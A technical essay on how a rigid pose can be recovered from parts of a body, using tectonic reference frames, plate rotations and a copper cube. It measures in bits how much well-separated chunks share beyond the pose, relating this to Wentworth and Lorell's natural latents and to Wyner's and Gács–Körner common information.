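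The ITRF therefore gives each station a velocity as well as a position. It also includes yearly and half-yearly movements for most stations, and a curve for the slow ground movement after a major earthquake. Altamimi and colleagues needed such curves at 118 sites, and leaving them out can cause errors of decimetres in a station's position. Even with these terms, they had to allow for 2,939 sudden changes in position or velocity in the records of 1,344 GNSS stations. About half came from changes or faults in the equipment and 677 from earthquakes, while 566 had no known cause.

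The techniques agree well when the movements are included. Altamimi and colleagues compared the techniques' estimates of polar motion, the movement of the Earth's rotation axis relative to the crust. Polar motion supplies two of the three angles of orientation. The table gives the typical difference between each technique's estimate and the combined result.

| Technique | Difference in microarcseconds | Equivalent on the ground |
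|---|---|---|
| GNSS | 20 | 0.6 mm |
| VLBI | 200 | 6 mm |
| SLR | 255 | 8 mm |
| DORIS | 300 | 9 mm |

The GNSS figure makes the agreement look better than it is, because GNSS dominates the combined result. The other rows are better evidence, since they compare largely separate measurements. The VLBI and SLR figures also include early decades, when both techniques were less accurate. Without station velocities, the observers on the Australian and Pacific plates would be off by more than these differences within about a month.

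The VLBI result is a good example of recovering a pose from a small subset. In 86 per cent of the VLBI sessions, the network had only three to nine stations. The technique gives the direction of the Earth's axis to within about a centimetre on the ground on average, though the larger sessions probably count for more in that average. Altamimi and colleagues used VLBI alone for the third angle, how far the Earth has turned about its axis, because the satellite techniques might be biased, so there is no similar comparison for that angle.

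*ITRF2020-u2024 is available on line* (Altamimi, 2025) announced the second update of this frame in September 2025, with data up to the end of 2024. *ITRF2020 Updates* (Altamimi, Rebischung and colleagues, 2026) reports that polar motion in the first update differs from the original by less than 2 microarcseconds at the reference date, or less than a tenth of a millimetre on the ground. This difference measures consistency more than accuracy, because the team deliberately aligns each update with ITRF2020.

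The frame's orientation is still a convention. By definition, the ITRF should have no net rotation relative to the Earth's surface as a whole. This resembles the Tisserand condition, with area in place of mass. Drewes, Seitz and Sánchez (2023), in *Realisation of the non-rotating Terrestrial Reference Frame*, object to the usual practice of aligning station velocities with a geological model to meet this requirement, because the model averages plate motion over millions of years and doesn't represent how the surface moves today. Their alternative uses measured velocities on an even grid and includes deformation within and between plates.

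The Earth's position also needs a convention, because the centre of its surface shifts relative to its centre of mass as air and water move around the planet with the seasons. Altamimi and colleagues report a shift of up to 3.5 mm either way along one axis.

### A rotation for each plate

On a sphere, a rigid plate can only turn about an axis through the centre. Three numbers describe its motion, two for where the axis meets the surface and one for the rate. If x is a station's position relative to the Earth's centre, its velocity is

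v = ω × x,

with the same ω for every station on the plate. Each station supplies two horizontal components of velocity, so two stations are enough to find ω. The others test whether the plate is rigid.

Kreemer and colleagues divided Earth's surface into 50 rigid plates and fitted new rotations for 36 of them. They report each plate's misfit as a reduced chi-squared, which is roughly the average squared difference between measured and predicted velocities, after dividing each difference by its measurement uncertainty. If the plate is rigid and the uncertainties are right, the reduced chi-squared should be about 1.

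| Plate | Reduced chi-squared |
|---|---|
| Pacific | 0.3 |
| South America | 0.5 |
| Australia | 1.0 |
| Africa | 1.1 |
| Antarctica | 1.3 |
| Eurasia | 6.1 |
| North America | 25.2 |

The values near 1 are weaker evidence of rigidity than they seem. Kreemer and colleagues doubled their uncertainties so that stable plates would have values closer to 1. Without the doubling, Australia's value would be about 4. The doubling can't explain the contrast between Australia and North America, because they applied the same factor everywhere.

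North America's misfits are typically about five times the uncertainty. A likely reason is that the land is still adjusting to the loss of its ice-age glaciers. In the ITRF2020 velocities, much of Canada is rising, and a belt to its south is sinking. Even so, the plate is nearly rigid. If a station's velocity is uncertain by 0.2 mm a year, such a misfit is 1 mm a year, whereas North America moves at up to 9 cm a year relative to the Pacific plate. *A GNSS-Derived Strain Rate Map of North America* (Zeng, 2026) maps the remaining deformation.

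*Towards an ITRF2020 plate motion model* (Altamimi, Métivier and colleagues, 2023) presents a newer plate model based on ITRF2020, using stations away from plate boundaries, areas of glacial adjustment and other deforming regions. This selection is sensible for measuring how the plates turn, but it makes them look more rigid than they are because it excludes the stations most likely to depart from rigid motion. EarthScope's *Plate Motion Calculator* offers both the ITRF2020 model and the one by Kreemer and colleagues.

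Measurement error is too small to account for the differences in velocity between plates. Where GNSS shares a site with VLBI or SLR, the horizontal velocities they measure typically differ by about 0.7 mm a year, whereas many plates move past one another at several centimetres a year.

About 14 per cent of the Earth's surface deforms too much for Kreemer and colleagues to treat it as rigid, so they divided it into 145,086 small cells and calculated how velocity changes from place to place. In *Strain Rates Along the Alpine-Himalayan Belt From a Comprehensive GNSS Velocity Field*, Castro-Perdomo, Jónsson and colleagues (2025) combined 42 published sets of velocities from one deforming region, the mountain belt that runs from Spain to Southeast Asia. They aligned each set to a common frame with three translation rates and three rotation rates, and the velocities at shared stations then differed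 by an average of 0.5 mm a year. So research teams agree closely on how each station moves, even where the stations don't move together as a rigid body.

The number of plates in a model also depends on the quality of the data. The 2004 version of the model by Kreemer and colleagues had 25 plates and 5,170 velocities, and the 2014 version had 50 plates and about 22,400. Cheng, Kreemer and colleagues have since collected about 35,000 velocities for the next version (*A New Global Database of Secular Horizontal GNSS Velocities*, 2025).

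### Scissors and molecules with hinges

The blades of a pair of scissors can turn relative to each other about a hinge. Two separate blades would need twelve numbers, six for each pose. The hinge joins them at one point and makes them turn about the same axis, which removes five. The remaining seven numbers are the pose of one blade and the angle between the two.

An observer who sees only one blade can find its pose, and therefore the position of the hinge and the direction of its axis, which are the five numbers that both blades encode. The observer can't find the other blade's angle, beyond knowing that it lies within the scissors' opening range. The chair argument therefore applies within each blade but only partly between them. A single pose fitted to the whole pair would point somewhere between the blades and match neither.

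Methanol has a similar structure. One end of the molecule, a carbon atom with three hydrogen atoms, can turn relative to the other end, an oxygen atom with one hydrogen. Because a single reference shape would suit only one angle between the two ends, *Vibrational infrared and Raman spectra of the methanol molecule* uses a reference shape that changes with this angle, and applies the Eckart condition to the shape for the current angle. Seven numbers again describe the molecule, apart from its small vibrations.

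Some proteins consist of two fairly stiff domains with a flexible hinge between them. If the hinge turns by 30°, an atom 4 nanometres from the hinge moves by about 2 nanometres, while vibration within a domain typically moves it by less than a tenth of a nanometre, so it makes sense to fit a separate pose to each domain.

### When to use more than one pose

We can test whether two parts share a pose by comparing their disagreement with the noise. Part A and part B each give an estimate of the object's six pose numbers. Let d be the difference between the estimates, and let P_A and P_B be their covariance matrices, which describe the expected errors. Then calculate

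q = dᵀ(P_A + P_B)⁻¹d.

If the parts share a pose and their errors are small, Gaussian and independent, q averages 6 and exceeds 22.5 only once in a thousand trials. A much larger value means a single pose and the current reference shape can't fit both parts. The half-degree disagreement in the corner example is within the expected noise, so those two observers have no reason to use two poses.

The test depends on an accurate noise estimate. Errors in GNSS positions persist over time, so a long record contains less independent information than it appears to. When Altamimi and colleagues allowed for this, the uncertainty in a GNSS station's velocity typically grew by a factor of 7.75. Anyone who ignored the effect would find far too many separate plates.

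A body can fail the test without needing another pose. The copper cube fails by a wide margin after 1 K of warming, but nobody would describe it as two objects. The right response depends on how the disagreement changes over time. If it stays constant, the reference shape is wrong and the observers should measure it again. If it follows a single variable such as temperature, they can add that variable to the description. Separate poses are useful when each part keeps its own shape but the parts keep moving relative to one another, as the blades of scissors do.

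Geodesists can treat tectonic plates as separate bodies, each with its own rotation, or as parts of one reference shape in which each station has a velocity. Both descriptions work because the plates move so steadily, and the ITRF uses the second. Ragazzo and colleagues model bodies such as the Moon with one Tisserand frame for the solid mantle and another for the fluid core, because the two can rotate differently.

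### Rope and cloth

A few poses aren't enough to describe a loose rope. A 10-metre rope that can change direction within 5 cm has about 200 stretches that can point in different directions. Each direction takes two numbers, so describing the rope's path takes about 400, plus three for the position of one end. If we divide the rope into two or ten parts, each part can still bend, and observers at its two ends will still disagree about its pose. We can treat the parts as rigid only when they are as short as the tightest bends.

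Cloth is worse because it extends in two directions. A tablecloth 1.5 metres square, with folds about 2 cm wide, has more than 5,000 patches that can face different ways. The patches aren't fully independent, because neighbours have to join up. Two patches a few millimetres apart have nearly the same pose, but an observer of one patch can predict very little about another half a metre away along the fabric. The fabric hardly stretches, so the second patch must be within half a metre of the first in a straight line, but it could be anywhere in that range and face in any direction.

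The number of poses needed also depends on what is happening to the object. When someone pulls the rope tight, all of its parts point the same way, so an observer can predict the line of the whole rope from a short piece. Only three numbers describe the pose of a tablecloth spread flat on a table, two for its position and one for its angle, and an observer can work them out from any large piece until someone picks the cloth up.

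## Checking what else the parts share

The pose of the copper cube also has to satisfy mediation, which means that once an observer knows the pose, seeing one part of the cube should reveal nothing more about any other part. To test this, we take two chunks and measure how much better an observer who already knows the pose exactly could predict the second chunk after seeing the first. The improvement, in bits, is the information that the two chunks share given the pose.

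### Temperature, load and material

Take two chunks 10 nanometres wide and 1 mm apart, each 2.5 mm from the centre of the cube. Thermal vibration moves each by about 2 picometres. If the cube is one kelvin warmer than the observer expects, expansion moves each 42 nanometres outward, more than 20,000 times as far. An observer who finds the first chunk 42 nanometres too far out can infer that the second has moved out as well.

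Suppose that an unknown condition moves both chunks by a typical distance S, and that each chunk also has its own independent vibration of size n. If both are Gaussian and S is much larger than n, the chunks share about

log₂(S/n) − ½ bits.

| What the observer doesn't know | Typical shift of each chunk | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature, to within 1 K | 42 nm | 14 bits |
| How the cube is ringing after a light tap | 1 nm | 9 bits |
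| The force of a clamp, to within 1 newton | 0.2 nm | 6 bits |
| Which of eight equally likely metals it is | not applicable | 3 bits |

Some of these conditions don't last. A temperature difference across the cube evens out in about a tenth of a second. But if a heater keeps one face warm, heat flows steadily through the metal, and the observer needs to know how the temperature varies across it.

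Internal stress can last for years. Hammering or uneven cooling leaves some regions of a metal stretched and others squeezed. In a cube with no outside load, these forces must balance across any cross-section, so a stretched chunk is evidence of squeezed metal elsewhere. Permanent stress is harmless if the observer has measured the reference shape, which already includes its effects.

The parts also share a stiffness, which an observer could estimate from the vibrations in one chunk. Schindler and Maggs (2011), in *Truncated correlations in video microscopy of colloidal solids*, simulated crystals and analysed only a window cut from each. With the obvious choice, a sharp-edged window, some of the estimated stiffnesses were too low, and a larger window didn't help. Giving less weight to particles near the window's edges removed most of the error.

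### Why the pose alone can't be the latent

The temperature is a problem for any version of the claim that leaves it out. Suppose an observer can work out the temperature from either of two parts, and some latent Λ makes the parts independent. Given Λ, the temperature found from the first part must be independent of the temperature found from the second. But these are the same number, and a number can be independent of itself only if there is no uncertainty left about it. Λ must therefore determine the temperature. Since the pose doesn't determine it, the pose alone can't make the parts independent.

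Wentworth and Lorell write that when a gas solidifies, its temperature and pressure are presumably no longer a natural latent. This is right if they mean temperature and pressure alone, because the parts of a solid also share a pose. But the parts of a solid in equilibrium still share a temperature, as the parts of the gas did.

Their remedy for acoustics and heat is to treat them as background. If B stands for the background variables, the two conditions become

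H(Λ | Xⱼ, B) ≤ ε for every j, and

P[X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ, B] = P[X₁ | Λ, B] × … × P[Xₙ | Λ, B].

Every observer is now given B, so the pose has to account only for what the parts share beyond B. Alternatively, we can add the temperature, the load and so on to the latent. It must then be possible to infer these as well as the pose from each part, which is a stronger requirement.

Small chunks can't meet this requirement. For the temperature to add less than 10⁻¹⁰ bits to what the two 10-nanometre chunks share, the observer must know it to within about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ K. How far the 85,000 atoms in one chunk have moved from their lattice sites gives the temperature only to within about 0.8 K, so the observer needs another source, such as a thermometer. A chunk one millimetre wide has enough atoms to give the temperature to within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ K in principle. That is precise enough for chunks of that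 size, so their pose and temperature can form a joint latent.

For a real solid, then, the pose is a natural latent only given the background, or as one component of a larger natural latent. The larger latent has to include the pose, by the same argument as for temperature. Each large part reveals the pose, so any latent that makes the parts independent has to determine it.

### Vibrations in chunks far apart

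Even if the observer knows the temperature, load, material and reference shape as well as the pose, the chunks still share some thermal vibration, because long-wavelength elastic modes move both of them.

The amount follows from how a solid responds to a push. In *One- and two-particle microrheology*, Levine and Lubensky calculated this response for small beads embedded in a soft material. A force F on a bead of radius b moves that bead by F/(6πbG), where G is the material's stiffness against shear. A second bead at a distance r along the line of the force moves by F/(4πrG). If the force is at right angles to the line between the beads and the material is hard to compress, the second bead moves half as far.

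In thermal equilibrium, the same responses determine how the beads move on their own. As Schindler and Maggs explain, the correlation between two displacements is proportional to the response of one point to a force on the other, which is why it falls as 1/r. Dividing the second bead's response by the first's gives a correlation coefficient of

ρ = 3b/(2r)

along the line between the beads, and half that in each of the two sideways directions. Copper is more compressible than these formulas assume and a chunk isn't a rigid bead, but neither difference changes the result by much.

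Two Gaussian variables with a small correlation ρ share about 0.72ρ² bits. For chunks 10 nanometres wide, b is about 5 nanometres, and at a distance of 1 mm the three correlations are 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. Together they give

0.72 × (5.6 + 1.4 + 1.4) × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹¹ bits,

or roughly 10⁻¹⁰. Seeing exactly where one chunk is would reduce the expected error in predicting the other by about three parts in a hundred billion.

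As a rule of thumb, two chunks of width a at a distance r share roughly (a/r)² bits. Only the ratio of width to distance matters, so two chunks 1 mm wide and 5 mm apart share about 0.04 bits, as do two chunks 10 nanometres wide and 50 nanometres apart. The rule assumes that the chunks are well inside a larger body, so it gives only the order of magnitude for chunks near the cube's surface.

### Halves that touch

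Two halves of the cube that meet at a cut share far more information, because every atom beside the cut pushes on atoms across it. Wolf, Verstraete and colleagues (2007) proved in *Area laws in quantum systems* that in many systems the shared information can grow only with the area of the boundary, which is called an area law.

Their proof for classical systems is short. If the atoms interact only over a limited range, the interior of one half affects the other half only through the layer of atoms next to the cut, so once we know the state of that layer, knowing the interior gives no further information about the other half. The two halves therefore can't share more information than the layer can hold, which is at most log₂ d bits per site if each site has d possible states.

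The theorem requires thermal equilibrium and forces of finite range. In the classical version, each site must also have a finite number of states. The quantum version requires a limit on the interaction energy between neighbours, and its bound is proportional to that energy divided by the temperature. A cube that someone has just struck isn't in equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It also doesn't strictly cover a cube at rest if we model the forces between atoms as ideal springs, because an atom's position can take infinitely many values and a spring's energy has no upper limit.

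Cramer, Eisert and colleagues, in *An entanglement-area law for general bosonic harmonic lattice systems*, treat particles joined by springs directly. If V is the matrix of spring constants, and V₁ and V₂ are its blocks for the two halves, the shared information in a classical system is exactly

½ log₂ (det V₁ × det V₂ / det V) bits.

They show that this grows in proportion to the area of the cut, provided that the ratio of V's largest eigenvalue to its smallest stays below a fixed limit as the system grows. A free solid doesn't satisfy that condition, because a larger block has longer and softer waves. For the copper cube, the ratio is around 10¹⁵ even excluding the motions of the cube as a whole. The review *Area laws for the entanglement entropy* (2008) states the classical result for spring systems on lattices of any shape.

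The closest calculation to the copper cube is by Katsinis and Pastras (2019), in *Area Law Behaviour of Mutual Information at Finite Temperature*. They computed the information shared across a spherical boundary in a field whose longest waves cost almost no energy, as in a free solid. At high temperature it was about 0.38 R²/s² nats, where R is the sphere's radius and s is the spacing of the lattice. (A nat is 1.44 bits.) This is about 0.03 nats for each patch of boundary the size of one lattice square. A cut through the middle of the cube has about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ such patches, and the atoms can move in three directions, so the halves share about

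1.9 × 10¹⁵ × 3 × 0.03 × 1.44 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁴ bits.

The measured correlation of 0.46 between neighbouring copper atoms gives a rough check. A pair with that correlation shares 0.17 bits, and about 6 × 10¹⁵ neighbouring pairs cross the cut. Adding them up gives 10¹⁵ bits, which is probably too high because many pairs have an atom in common. The true figure is likely between these two estimates.

We could add the vibrations near the cut to the background, but that would take around 10¹⁵ numbers, and the six numbers of the pose would no longer summarize much.

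The information shared between the cube's parts depends on the spring constants but not on the temperature, because heating the cube makes every displacement larger by the same factor and leaves the correlations unchanged. Enough heating does reduce the shared information in systems with a finite number of states per site, such as the tiny magnets in a model of iron. Yousefi and Rezakhani (2026), in *Exact High-Temperature Quantum Area Law*, prove that above a certain temperature, the information shared per unit of boundary in these systems falls at least as fast as the inverse square of the temperature. Katsinis and Pastras explain that when a system with finitely many states is hot enough, its states become almost equally likely, whereas a spring can always stretch farther.

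Leaving a gap between the halves works much better. The metal in the gap stays where it is, but belongs to neither half. Correlated movements with wavelengths much shorter than the gap don't reach across it, and roughly (L/w)² independent movements with longer wavelengths fit into a cut of side L, where w is the width of the gap. In the simplest spring model, the halves then share about 0.1(L/w)² bits. A gap of one micrometre reduces the shared information to about 10⁷ bits, and a gap of one millimetre to about 10 bits.

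### The resampling argument

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth reached the same conclusion about distant parts without using elasticity. His argument is based on repeatedly resampling one patch of a gear given the others.

The metal around any one patch can be divided into nested layers. Each piece of metal interacts directly only with its neighbours, so information about the patch must pass through every layer to reach distant metal. The amount of information can fall from one layer to the next, but it can't rise or go below zero, so it must level off. Beyond that point, each layer passes on everything it receives. Wentworth argues that only a quantity that one can calculate exactly from each layer alone can be passed on without loss.

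Such a quantity also survives resampling, because the other layers still determine it when one layer is redrawn. Once we know everything that survives, the patch is independent of metal far away.

An unknown temperature survives the redrawing along with the gear's rotation, because each redrawn patch has to match the temperature of the rest. Wentworth assumes that only the rotation survives. The answer to the question he left open in *Anatomy of a Gear* is therefore that the summary has to include the temperature as well as the rotation speed, unless the temperature is part of the background.

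Wentworth uses a stick measured n times, each time with a random error, to show why the argument needs an infinitely large system. Each round of redrawing the length from the measurements, and then the measurements from the length, shifts the estimate by about 1/√n of the measurement error. After many more than n rounds, no information about the original length remains. Information about a finite gear's rotation would be lost in the same way, although it might take an extremely long time. The theorem therefore lets both the number of patches and the number of rounds go to infinity. Wentworth knew that the order of these limits matters and left it for a mathematician to work out.

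*Natural Abstractions*, a later review and critique of this research, includes a formal proof of the Telephone Theorem, the earlier result behind the nested layers. A reader commenting on Wentworth's essay points out another gap: nothing in the argument shows that the amount of surviving information is small. For a stiff solid, physics fills that gap, because we can list the quantities that survive and there are few of them.

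The theorem also doesn't give the distance that counts as far enough. In a real gear, no layer gives the rotation exactly, and vibrations fade with distance without ever reaching zero. Elasticity theory gives the rate at which they fade. A chunk 10 nanometres wide shares about 10⁻⁵ bits with an entire shell of metal 1 mm away. This is 100,000 times what it shares with a single chunk at that distance, but still very little.

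### Which divisions of the cube work

The table compares several ways of choosing two parts of the cube, for an observer who already knows the pose and the background. All the figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| The two parts | Shared information |
|---|---|
| Each atom assigned to a half by coin toss | 10²² bits |
| Two halves that touch | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits |
| Two halves with a 1 mm gap between them | 10 bits |
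| Two chunks 1 mm wide, 5 mm apart | 0.04 bits |
| Two chunks 1 µm wide, 5 mm apart | 4 × 10⁻⁸ bits |
| Two chunks 10 nm wide, 1 mm apart | 10⁻¹⁰ bits |

The first two divisions fail badly, even though either half gives the pose very precisely. The claim holds for compact chunks separated by many times their width. Smaller chunks improve mediation but give the pose less precisely. A chunk one micrometre wide is a good compromise, because it still gives the position of the far corner of the cube to within about 3 nanometres.

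The number of chunks also matters, because every pair adds a little to the total. If we spread 10-nanometre chunks evenly through the cube, the total reaches about one bit at roughly a million chunks. Neighbouring chunks are then still about 0.1 mm apart, and all the chunks together fill only a trillionth of the cube's volume. The pose is therefore a good natural latent over a modest number of well-separated samples of the metal, but not over parts that together make up the whole cube.

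## Measuring the errors in bits and applying the translation theorem

An observer can work out the pose from a compact chunk of the copper cube, and well-separated chunks share very little information beyond the pose and the background. These facts concern one observer's model, but the chair example is also meant to cover other observers, who might describe the same metal with quite different variables. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem connects the observers' models, and the strength of its guarantee depends on the redundancy and mediation errors.

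### A mediator determines any redundant latent

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observed parts, X₁ and X₂. Bob's latent Λ makes the parts independent, up to a mediation error ε_med. Alice can work out her latent Λ′ from either part alone, up to a redundancy error ε_red. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

If both errors are zero, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. If they are small, knowing the value of Bob's latent leaves little uncertainty about Alice's.

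In an earlier essay, Wentworth and Lorell picture Λ as the only pipe through which information can get from one part to the other. Λ′ is present in both parts, so it must have gone through the pipe, and anyone who looks inside can find it.

Wentworth and Lorell's proof uses diagrams, but two parts of it can be done in a few lines of algebra. I(A; B | C) is the mutual information of A and B given C, the number of bits that A provides about B to someone who already knows C.

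1. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁). The second term is at most ε_red, because X₁ alone determines Λ′ that well.
2. The first term is at most I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂), because X₂ and Λ′ together provide at least as much information about X₁ as Λ′ does.
3. Of these two quantities, the first is ε_med. The second is at most H(Λ′ | X₂), which is at most ε_red.

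Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example is a coin with an unknown bias, for which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε_med is zero. The majority result in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority. The second batch leaves it uncertain only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, and the average uncertainty is 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the first batch's majority result to within 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own majority result exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound improves to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is fairly tight in this example.

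### What another model of the cube must contain

For the cube, Alice's latent is the pose rounded to the nearest nanometre in position and the nearest ten-millionth of a radian in orientation. In a room one metre on each side, the latent takes about 166 bits to write down, 90 for the position and 76 for the orientation.

As with the coin's majority result, the uncertainty comes from estimates that fall close to a boundary. If the step size Δ is much larger than the noise n, the average uncertainty is about

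2.6 × n/Δ bits.

For the coin, one boundary in a range of length 1 and an effective noise of 0.022 again give 0.058. A chunk one millimetre wide determines the orientation to within about 6 × 10⁻¹² radians and the position of the cube's centre to within about 0.05 picometres. The uncertainty is then less than 0.0002 bits for each of the six numbers, or about 0.001 bits in total.

Bob can use any variables he likes, as long as they explain how the two chunks agree. If he ignores the vibrations shared by chunks 5 mm apart, his mediation error is about 0.04 bits. Alice's pose is then uncertain by at most

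0.04 + 2 × 0.001 ≈ 0.04 bits

for someone who knows Bob's latent. Bob's model must therefore contain almost all of the 166 bits. This calculation assumes that both observers know the background, such as the temperature and the load. The proof works in the same way if every quantity in it is conditional on the background.

This result requires only that Alice's latent be redundant. She can round the pose as coarsely as she likes, and her latent doesn't have to explain everything the chunks share.

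The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the chunks and agree on how to divide the metal into parts. Bob can still use smaller parts than Alice if his latent makes every individual atom independent, because it then makes groups of atoms independent too. But if he treats the whole cube as one observed variable, his latents don't have to explain any agreement between its chunks, and the theorem doesn't require them to contain anything about the pose.

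The theorem also doesn't determine the form in which Bob's model contains the pose. Chunk 1 counts as a mediator, because nothing about chunk 1 remains unknown once it has been seen. Bob's latent could therefore be a list of 8.5 × 10¹⁹ atomic positions, from which Alice would have to calculate the pose. A reader's review of Wentworth and Lorell's earlier essay makes a similar point, that a model may store a latent without making it easy to access. This matters less for communication than for interpreting the model from outside.

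The same choice of latent shows why redundancy is necessary. Bob could use chunk 1 or chunk 2 alone as his mediator. If Alice wants to be sure that his latent contains hers whatever mediator he uses, her latent must be a function of each chunk alone, which is the redundancy condition.

### Half a bit for each coordinate

Alice avoided a difficulty by rounding the pose. An exact position has infinitely many digits, and no chunk gives them all.

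Suppose two separated parts each give a reading of one position coordinate. Each reading has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation n, and beforehand every position in the room is equally likely. After one reading, the position has a variance of n². After both, the best estimate is their average, and the variance is n²/2. The entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance v is ½ log₂(2πev), so the second reading reduces the uncertainty by

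½ log₂(n²) − ½ log₂(n²/2) = ½ bit.

The noise cancels out, so better instruments don't change the result.

If the readings differ in quality, the number of bits the second one adds depends on which comes first. The second adds only 0.007 bits if it is ten times noisier than the first, but 3.3 bits if the first is ten times noisier. Redundancy has to hold for each part, so the noisier part determines the error.

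Six numbers specify a pose. If two parts measure all six with the same covariance matrix, combining their measurements halves every variance, so the second part adds three bits. This holds even if the errors in the six numbers are correlated with each other.

Small chunks in different places don't meet this condition. Each chunk gives its own location much more precisely than it gives the cube's orientation, and two precise locations far apart fix the direction of the line between them. For chunks of width a at a distance r, with the vibration errors from earlier, the second chunk adds about

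1 + log₂(4 + r²/a²) bits.

This is 3 bits when r is zero, about 6 bits for chunks 1 mm wide and 5 mm apart, and about 26 bits for chunks one micrometre wide and the same distance apart. The last figure is a significant fraction of the roughly 190 bits that one such chunk provides about the pose. Nearly all the extra information is about the orientation.

For a single position coordinate the loss is small. Half of the cube gives its position to about 10⁻¹⁵ metres. Locating it that precisely along one side of a one-metre room takes

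log₂(10¹⁵) ≈ 50 bits,

so half a bit is one per cent of the total.

### Coarse and fine rounding

Rounding the coordinate to larger steps makes it more redundant but increases the mediation error, because the two parts still share the finer digits that rounding removes. The table gives both errors in bits for one coordinate, with the step size in multiples of the noise n.

| Step size | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
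|---|---|---|
| n/10 | 5.4 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| n | 2.1 | 0.004 |
| 5n | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 100n | 0.026 | 4.1 |
| 10,000n | 0.0003 | 11 |
| 1,000,000n | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 17 |

With steps much larger than the noise, the mediation error is approximately log₂(Δ/5.8n). Making the steps ten times larger divides the redundancy error by ten but leaves another 3.3 bits of agreement unexplained. The best compromise is a step about five times the noise, where both errors are close to half a bit.

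Alice's nanometre rounding is far from this compromise. Two chunks one millimetre wide agree on each coordinate much more closely than a nanometre, and her latent leaves about 12 bits of that agreement unexplained. It is an excellent redundant latent but a poor mediator, so it isn't a good natural latent. The unrounded pose explains all the agreement, but no chunk can supply every digit of it. When Wentworth and Lorell call the pose a natural latent, they rely on the rounded and unrounded versions being close enough to count as one variable. For this cube, the two versions differ by about 12 bits per coordinate at Alice's chosen precision and by about half a bit at the best precision.

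Very fine digits can also make the parts dependent. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with many rolls of a biased die. The bias is a good natural latent, but the exact frequencies of the six results are not, because anyone who knows them and has seen all but one of the rolls can work out the missing one. The cube has the same problem if we divide it into two halves and define its position as the exact average over all its atoms. Someone who knows this average and sees one half can calculate the exact average position of the other half, so the halves are not independent given the average. Blurring the average slightly removes the problem, and the problem is small for chunks that make up a tiny fraction of the cube, because they barely affect the average.

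### Two older measures of what variables share

Information theorists had studied both of these extremes by the mid-1970s. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much information two observers can extract from their separate observations if their answers must always match. The Gács–Körner common information is the maximum entropy such an answer can have. In 1975, Aaron Wyner asked how few bits a variable can contain about the two observations if they are independent given that variable. This minimum is Wyner's common information.

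These correspond to perfect redundancy and perfect mediation. The mutual information always lies between them, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

For example, two people glance at an arrow painted on the side of the cube and report whether it points up or down. Each direction is equally likely, and their reports differ a tenth of the time. The Gács–Körner common information is zero, because the two people can be certain of giving matching answers only if they give a fixed answer that ignores their reports. The mutual information is 0.53 bits. A formula quoted by Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, gives 0.87 bits for Wyner's measure. The arrow's true direction achieves this value when each person is independently wrong 5.3 per cent of the time.

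For two Gaussian readings with a positive correlation ρ, the mutual information is ½ log₂(1/(1 − ρ²)) and Wyner's common information is ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). The Gács–Körner common information is zero, because every pair of readings is possible. *Introduction*, the first of the 2026 essays on Gaussian natural latents, makes the stronger claim that a latent that satisfies exact redundancy is independent of everything in the system. For a coordinate of the cube in a one-metre room, with noise of 10⁻¹⁵ metres, the Gács–Körner common information is still zero, the mutual information is about 47 bits, and Wyner's common information is about 48 bits.

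The one-bit gap between 47 and 48 is the source of the half bits. The essays derive a rule that holds for any two observations and any latent. The two redundancy errors, by the looser measure of what one observation adds to the other, always add up to

(information in the latent about both observations) − (their mutual information) + (mediation error).

If the mediation error is zero, the latent must contain at least Wyner's common information. The redundancy errors then add up to at least log₂(1 + ρ) bits, or about half a bit each when the readings are nearly alike.

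### Allowing a little unexplained agreement

Wyner also considered a relaxed problem, in which the latent may leave a limited amount of agreement unexplained. For most distributions nobody has an explicit formula for the answer, as *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020) points out, and even for the two people looking at the arrow there is only a bound and a conjecture. Sula and Gastpar solved it for Gaussian variables by proving that no other kind of latent does better than a Gaussian one. The 2026 essays combine their formula with the sum rule. If a latent leaves no more agreement than a correlation of α would produce, at least one of its two redundancy errors must be

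½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + α)) bits or more.

Allowing some unexplained agreement lowers the redundancy error, most steeply at first. When ρ is nearly 1, the first hundredth of a bit lowers it from 0.50 to 0.42 bits. The two errors become equal at α = ½, where each is ½ log₂(4/3), or about 0.21 bits. For a coordinate that two chunks measure equally well, no latent can make both errors smaller than that. For six such coordinates, the limit is about 1.25 bits.

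The latent that achieves this balance is a third reading of the coordinate, with the same noise as the other two. Because the three readings are interchangeable, the redundancy error (the information the second reading adds about the third when the first is known) equals the mediation error (the information the first adds about the second when the third is known).

More or less noise in the third reading gives the other points on the curve.

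| Noise in the latent | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| none (the true position) | 0.50 | 0 |
| n | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 3n | 0.037 | 1.2 |
| 10n | 0.0036 | 2.8 |

Sula and Gastpar also treat observations with many coordinates. They first rewrite the two observations as a list of independent pairs, each with its own correlation. The best latent then reduces every correlation above a certain level to that level and leaves weaker correlations unchanged. *Introduction* calls this level a waterline and predicts that as observers move farther apart and their correlations weaken, the concepts they share will lose components one at a time instead of gradually blurring.

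For two chunks 10 nanometres wide and a millimetre apart, the pose coordinates have correlations extremely close to 1, while the shared vibrations have correlations below 10⁻⁵. Any waterline between these values keeps the pose and drops the vibrations, leaving about 10⁻¹⁰ bits unexplained. When the cube's two halves touch, the same choice leaves at least 10¹⁴ bits unexplained, because so many weakly correlated pairs lie along the cut.

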